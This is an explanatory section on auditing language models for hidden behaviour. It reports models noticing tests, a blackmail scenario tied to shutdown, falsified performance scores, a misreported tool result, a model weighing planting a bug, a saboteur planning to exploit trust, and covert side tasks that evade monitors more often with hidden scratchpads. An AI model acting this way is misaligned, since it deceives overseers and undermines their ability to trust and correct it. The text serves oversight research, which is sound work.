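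### When a model recognises the test

In these games, the auditors could in principle see the hidden behaviour in an ordinary conversation. They are less certain to see it if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined this possibility with a well-known test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. From the messages, the model discovers one executive's affair, and it also finds out that this person intends to switch it off before the day ends.

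The researchers ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, but in 71 percent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "survival" at some points in the prompt and "fake" and "fictional" at others. The researchers then removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens suggesting the scenario was fake, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock", at every position in the middle layers.

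| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model called the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs with attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, typically on the grounds that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation, so its good behaviour did not depend only on spotting the test. But an auditor who counted outputs would have found no blackmail in 180 unaltered runs, which would have suggested a true rate below about 1.7 percent. With the directions removed, the rate was 7 percent.

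Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives a simpler explanation for part of this. Removing the direction for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that hasn't written that the scenario is fictional may then reason differently. The effect could therefore come from the text rather than from a silent belief. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in the runs where it didn't mention a test. But there were only about 52 such runs, and finding no blackmail in them is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent. That is close to the 7 percent in the altered runs, so this comparison is weak support.

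The effects were smaller in later models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report it publishes with a new model), Anthropic steered the model away from several representations of being tested. Steering away from some of them slightly increased attempted blackmail, while steering with random directions did not. On broader audits, random directions also made behaviour somewhat worse, so part of that change came from disturbing the model in any direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that blackmail stayed near zero under every kind of steering, but one direction made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts.

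The near-zero result for Opus 4.6 would be more reassuring if the steering had removed the model's awareness of the test. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a version of the model finetuned to describe activations in words. The model almost stopped writing about being in a test, but the oracle's descriptions still often mentioned a test. This measure probably overstates silent awareness, because a transcript counted if any of 50 descriptions suggested it. If each description had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, 64 percent of transcripts would count by chance.

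When a model writes "this is a test", the auditor knows that its behaviour may not carry over to real use. It is harder to catch a model that notices the test but doesn't write that down, and this still happens. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness of being tested or graded, which the model didn't always put into words.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic measured how often a judge model mistook Petri's transcript for a real one. Giving Petri real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent in scenarios about reward hacking. A realistic setting helped much less when the task itself was implausible or the stakes were very high.

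### Silent assessments in production audits

Models form many other assessments that they don't write down. A user told one Claude model about taking a dose of Tylenol and added, "all my pain is gone". Partway through that sentence, before the user had asked for anything, the J-lens showed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg.

Such readings have helped explain strange behaviour in audits. In one audit, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability research. The automated auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team during a scandal. The model knew that the user couldn't see the search results. It wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field and left the reports out.

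Anyone who compared the reply with the search results could see the omission, but not the reason for it. In the model's activations, Anthropic found sparse autoencoder components for prompt injection (text planted to take control of a model) and for "holding back one's true thoughts". The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" on the search results. Anthropic concluded that the model had correctly taken the reports for planted text and had learned in training to ignore such text without comment. That explanation is less alarming than a plan to deceive, but Anthropic was concerned that the model seemed to represent its silence as concealment.

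An output-based method gave much the same result. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, the imagined user explained that the search results were fakes meant to test the assistant. The assessment therefore appeared in the model's text, but only when the model wrote in a role other than its usual one.

A case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how easy it is to misread activations. A tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. An early analysis found components related to deception, so Anthropic traced how the model had produced the number. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it used the tool, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's. The deception-related components were active on the words after the false report. They seem to reflect the model's recognition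 of what it had just written, rather than an intention that caused the false report.

In another audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and began to consider planting one and presenting it as a discovery. Before anything in the text suggested deception, the J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add". In a separate audit, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures. A monitor that checked the edits could have caught the false scores without the J-lens. The activations offered an earlier warning and some evidence that the model wasn't just mistaken, which matters when deciding how to respond.

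These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a suspicious reading accompanies innocent behaviour. More generally, the system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its activations indicate it is aware at the time that it is crossing a line.

### What written reasoning adds

Output monitoring can catch much more when a model writes out its reasoning, because this moves information from activations into text. A single pass through the layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps, but a model can continue past that limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. Nanda argues that hard tasks therefore push models to put their intermediate results in the text, where a monitor can read them.

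An employee pressed one of the three saboteurs to release another AI model without permission, claiming emergency powers. The saboteur looked up the claimed powers, found that they didn't exist and refused. These actions alone would have counted in its favour, since a well-behaved model would have done the same. But in its reasoning, the model mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that, if this was a test, refusing might earn trust that it could exploit later.

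Tests with a monitor support the same conclusion. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task while a second model watches for it. In one setting, Opus 4.6 succeeded without detection in 16 percent of attempts. When it could also plan in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor, that rose to 46 percent. Anthropic considers the hidden scratchpad less realistic, but the result suggests that a monitor is much less effective when it can't see a model's planning.

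Monitoring written reasoning also works only if the reasoning means what it appears to mean. To look for hidden codes, Anthropic finetuned one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 math solutions along with reasoning written by a more fully trained version, and a second copy on paraphrases of the same reasoning. If the wording or punctuation had carried information the model needed, paraphrasing would have erased most of it, and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies scored about the same on a math competition, and an earlier test on Opus 4.5 had a similar result.

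This is good evidence that the model's mathematical reasoning didn't rely on a code. But it can't show that the written reasoning was complete, because paraphrasing doesn't affect thoughts the model never wrote down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to Anthropic's later audits. It adds that the evaluator models come largely from the same family, so they may share blind spots.

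Anthropic thinks current models are unlikely to consistently underperform on purpose without sometimes mentioning it, but is less confident about future ones. Taylor and colleagues cite 2025 work by Korbak and colleagues on the fragility of current monitoring. Nanda also doubts that monitoring written reasoning will work forever, since larger models can do more in a single pass and may need to write less. Anthropic has since become more cautious about alignment in general. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

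### What activation readings miss or get wrong

Reading activations could reveal some of what is missing from a model's reasoning. Once researchers have built the J-lens for a model, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a company could use it to pick out transcripts for people to examine.

False alarms are the main practical difficulty. Opus 4.5 has a sparse autoencoder component that responds to fraud and deception, but it also became active when a user asked the model to play a part in harmless call-centre training. Changing activations can also mislead auditors. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent as it followed these false leads.

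Most of these methods also require someone to know in advance which concepts to look for. The blackmail experiment used a list of words about tests, and it would have missed the same suspicion if the model had represented it differently. According to Nanda, an auditing agent with the J-lens did much worse on reward hacking than on some other problems, perhaps because a single word such as "reward" is too ambiguous.

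Some behaviour may give monitors no useful signal. A well-practised habit can bypass the J-space, as happened with line lengths. A backdoor may leave nothing for a defection probe to detect until its trigger appears, although activation-matched finetuning can sometimes find clues earlier. A model can also learn during training to weaken these monitors.

### Which check could reveal what

A third kind of check, which doesn't require the trigger, is to compare a model's weights with those of an earlier or clean version. The auditor needs a trustworthy version, and the difference includes everything that training changed, most of it harmless. The method worked well for preferences that had spread through number sequences, but it may do worse with behaviours that aren't tied to particular words.

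Anthropic compares versions of a model using their activations on chosen prompts. These comparisons found a sharp rise in evaluation awareness during the training of Sonnet 4.5 and nothing alarming in Opus 4.6. They belong with the activation readings in the table below because they depend on the prompts.

| Kind of information | Output checks | Activation readings | Weight comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
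| Information that nothing later in the model reads | Nothing, since it has no effect | The information itself, if the auditor knows what to look for | Whether further training has added a part that reads it |
| Information that matters only under rare conditions | Its effect, if a test meets the condition | The information, but not what the model would do with it | A change in the parts that use it |
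| A direction that rarely varies | Its effect, if some input moves the activation along it | Little on ordinary inputs, unless researchers also push along the direction | A change in how strongly later layers respond to it |
| A behaviour in the weights that awaits a trigger | Nothing before the trigger, then the behaviour if it is recognisable | Often a strong signal after the trigger, and sometimes clues on related prompts | That something changed, and sometimes its subject, but no method can find every backdoor |
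| An unspoken assessment, such as "this is a test" | Its consequences, or the assessment itself if the model writes it in its reasoning | Often the concept, with false alarms | Little, because the assessment depends on the input |
| A coded message in text | The text, but perhaps not the message | Signs of decoding in the receiving model | A trait that the message has trained into the receiver |
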